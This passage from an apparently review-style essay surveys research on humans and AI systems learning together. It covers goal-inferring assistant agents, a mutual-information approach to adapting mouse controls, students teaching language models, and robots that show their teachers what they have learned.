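| | Moving is free | Moving costs the principal 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Principal alone** | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| **With an assistant that has no memory** | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| **With the full assistant** | 4.6 | 3.6 |
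| **With an assistant that is told the goal** | 4.9 | 4.0 |

When the penalty for moving was high, the principal moved only a little and the assistant earned 3.2 of the 3.6 points. In some games the principal didn't move at all, and the assistant inferred the target from that. Without memory, the assistant scored low, which shows that it needed to remember what the principal had done earlier in the game.

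Other behaviours appeared when the programs could see only the squares around them. In one version, the assistant followed the principal until a move revealed the target. In another, the assistant sometimes already had this information, so the principal didn't need to signal every time. The assistant learned to step into the principal's view when it lacked the information, and the principal then moved closer to the object only if they should collect it.

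Woodward and colleagues also tested the assistants with ten people who knew nothing about the research. Each person played 20 games with an assistant and 20 alone, in random order. The pairs averaged 4.2 points, about 11% more than the 3.8 people averaged alone. The difference was statistically significant when each person's scores with and without help were compared.

The assistant collected only the wrong kind of object in 12% of games. Excluding those games, the pairs averaged 4.7 points, about the same as the 4.6 that assistants averaged with the programs they had trained with. The assistants could therefore coordinate with people but sometimes misread them. Each assistant had practised with a single partner and may have relied on its habits. In one version of the game, for example, both programs always began by moving in the same direction, but that direction differed between training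 runs. The researchers suggest training each assistant with a range of partners.

### When the teacher is learning too

The people in Woodward and colleagues' study knew the goal of every game, so only the assistant could be mistaken about it. Results are harder to interpret when the teacher is still learning the task too. Suppose a beginner and a robot start by cooking four good dinners out of ten and later cook eight. The robot may have taken over while the beginner learned nothing, or the beginner may have become a good cook while the robot just follows along. To tell these apart, researchers need to test the pair together, the robot without the beginner, and the beginner without the robot, both before and after training.

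Studies often measure only how well people and AI systems perform together. The TALENTS study, for example, compared team scores, and the RILI tower study counted matching blocks, so neither shows what people could do alone afterwards. The assistive bandit experiments used only simulated people.

Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024), in *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, searched for studies in which people and machines adapt to each other. Their main table covers 77 reports, more than half two or three years old at the time. About half of the studies with a stated sample size had fewer than 20 participants.

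One of the larger studies, by Nikolaidis and colleagues (2017), examined mutual adaptation between people and robots with 170 participants. Zhao and colleagues (2022) had 108 people do a simulated search-and-rescue task with an AI that adapts to individuals. Li and colleagues (2021) studied 104 people playing a team game with an agent that tries to identify and complement their way of playing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2017) tested, with 48 participants, whether practice under varied conditions helps people and robots develop joint strategies for new tasks. The review's table classifies these studies by themes such as performance, trust and decision-making. It gives no effect sizes, and its entries for these four studies don't cover what people could later do alone.

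An experiment by Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, shows how hard it is to separate the two sides' learning. Twelve people moved a cursor to a target with a mouse whose directions the researchers had rotated by a random angle. A program adjusted the angle without knowing the target or receiving any feedback. It tried to maximise the mutual information

I(command; change on screen) = H(commands) − H(commands | change on screen)

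where H is uncertainty. The score is high when a person uses many different commands overall, but the same change on the screen nearly always follows the same command. Reddy and colleagues reasoned that people give erratic commands when a control confuses them, so a higher score should mean a more intuitive control.

Each person tried five random angles for ten rounds each. They also used the adaptive version for up to 300 rounds, with at most half an hour of training. People eventually performed much better with the adaptive version than with the random angles, and across people, performance correlated closely with the information score (rank correlation 0.87). The program usually settled on either the normal directions or a complete reversal. Mutual information is the same for both, but people find a reversed mouse fairly easy to get used to.

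Some people used the adaptive version first and others used it second, so general practice with the task is unlikely to explain the result. But people spent only ten rounds on each random angle and far longer with the adaptive version. That version probably changed little once it had found a good angle, so part of the improvement could have come from people getting used to that angle. Testing the final version on newcomers would show how good the control itself had become. The people in the study also already knew where they wanted the cursor to go, so they had to learn to use a tool but didn't have to work out a goal.

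The information score can also undervalue help. In older data from a moon-landing game, an assistant prevented crashes by overriding many of the player's commands. This lowered the score based on the commands' immediate effects, even though the player gained more control over how the game ended. The score matched performance only when it was based on how commands affected the end of the game.

### Learning by teaching a language model

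Research on *learning by teaching* measures what students themselves learn when they explain a subject to someone else, or to a program called a teachable agent. In Betty's Brain, an early example, students taught a virtual agent by drawing a map of how concepts relate. With language models, students can now teach in ordinary conversation.

According to *Chrysalis* (2025), three studies from 2024 and 2025 found that people who taught a language model learned more than a control group. It also describes a 2025 study by Love and colleagues, in which talking with the agent worked better than choosing from ready-made sentences but was slower. *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains* (2025) applies the approach to music, and *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (2026) to vocabulary.

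*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that teaching helps the teacher learn because teachers have to reorganise what they know, find explanations and notice gaps in their own understanding. Students also try harder when they believe they are teaching someone, even a program. But without guidance, they may just give the answers. The music study describes a similar problem, *knowledge-telling*, in which students repeat what they remember without thinking it through.

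These exercises are usually not meant to teach the AI. A general language model may already have the knowledge being taught and only simulate a beginner, in which case better answers at the end don't show that it has learned anything. Machine unlearning, which removes knowledge from a model, could make it more of a real beginner, so that researchers could measure both the person's progress and the model's.

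The table shows what each line of research measured.

| | Team's score | What the AI learned | What the person could do alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Thomaz and colleagues' cake-baking robot** | No | Yes, tested without the teacher | No |
| **Woodward and colleagues' assistant** | Yes | Partly, from how often it chose the wrong target | No, solo games served only as a comparison |
| **Reddy and colleagues' mouse control** | Yes | Partly, from the angle it settled on | No |
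| **Language-model students described in *Chrysalis*** | Not the aim | Not the aim | Yes, compared with a control group |

None of these studies measured all three outcomes, so they can't show whether a person and an AI can both get better at a task by learning it together. The learning gains from teaching a model don't answer this question either, because students in these exercises usually have lessons to draw on. A beginner without lessons might teach the AI a mistake and then take its agreement as confirmation.

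### Showing the teacher what the AI has learned

An AI could help its teacher by showing what it has understood so far. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways a robot can do this. The robot can act out what it has learned, or ask questions that reveal what it's unsure about. For example, if it offers to carry a chair leg either towards the table or away from it, the person can tell that it knows how to hold the leg but not where to put it. The robot can also show what it has learned directly, for instance by highlighting the places it has learned to reach.

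The review concludes that such feedback can improve people's teaching and increase their trust in the robot. Habibian and colleagues also ran their own study, in which people guided a robot arm by hand while it signalled what it had learned. They report that the signals improved the interaction for both the person and the robot.

Seeing what a learner currently prefers, however, isn't enough to make people teach every kind of learner equally well. Chuang and colleagues gave all their participants a "brain scanner" display of the dog's current preferences and planned moves, but people still did worse with the far-sighted dogs. Since everyone had the display, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped. People may also need to know how the learner will respond to their next reward. Hilpert and colleagues' participants could already judge progress fairly well from behaviour alone, so a simple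 progress bar might add little. An explanation of how the AI uses feedback could be more useful.

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that a robot could visibly undo its last action after criticism, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up, so people would see that the criticism had worked.

Any such display will also change the teacher's feedback. A teacher who sees that a robot has mastered a step may stop praising the robot for it, and a program like TAMER could then unlearn the step. Designers therefore need to choose the display and the learning method together.

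A teacher who is still working out their own preferences may learn more from trying the alternatives than from seeing the AI's current guess. Habibian and colleagues describe a powered leg brace that lets the wearer try different ways of walking and learns from their reactions. Wearers may not know beforehand which gait they prefer, but they can compare the options by feel. Trying them gives both the wearer and the machine new information, whereas a display of the machine's guess might only repeat the wearer's first impression.
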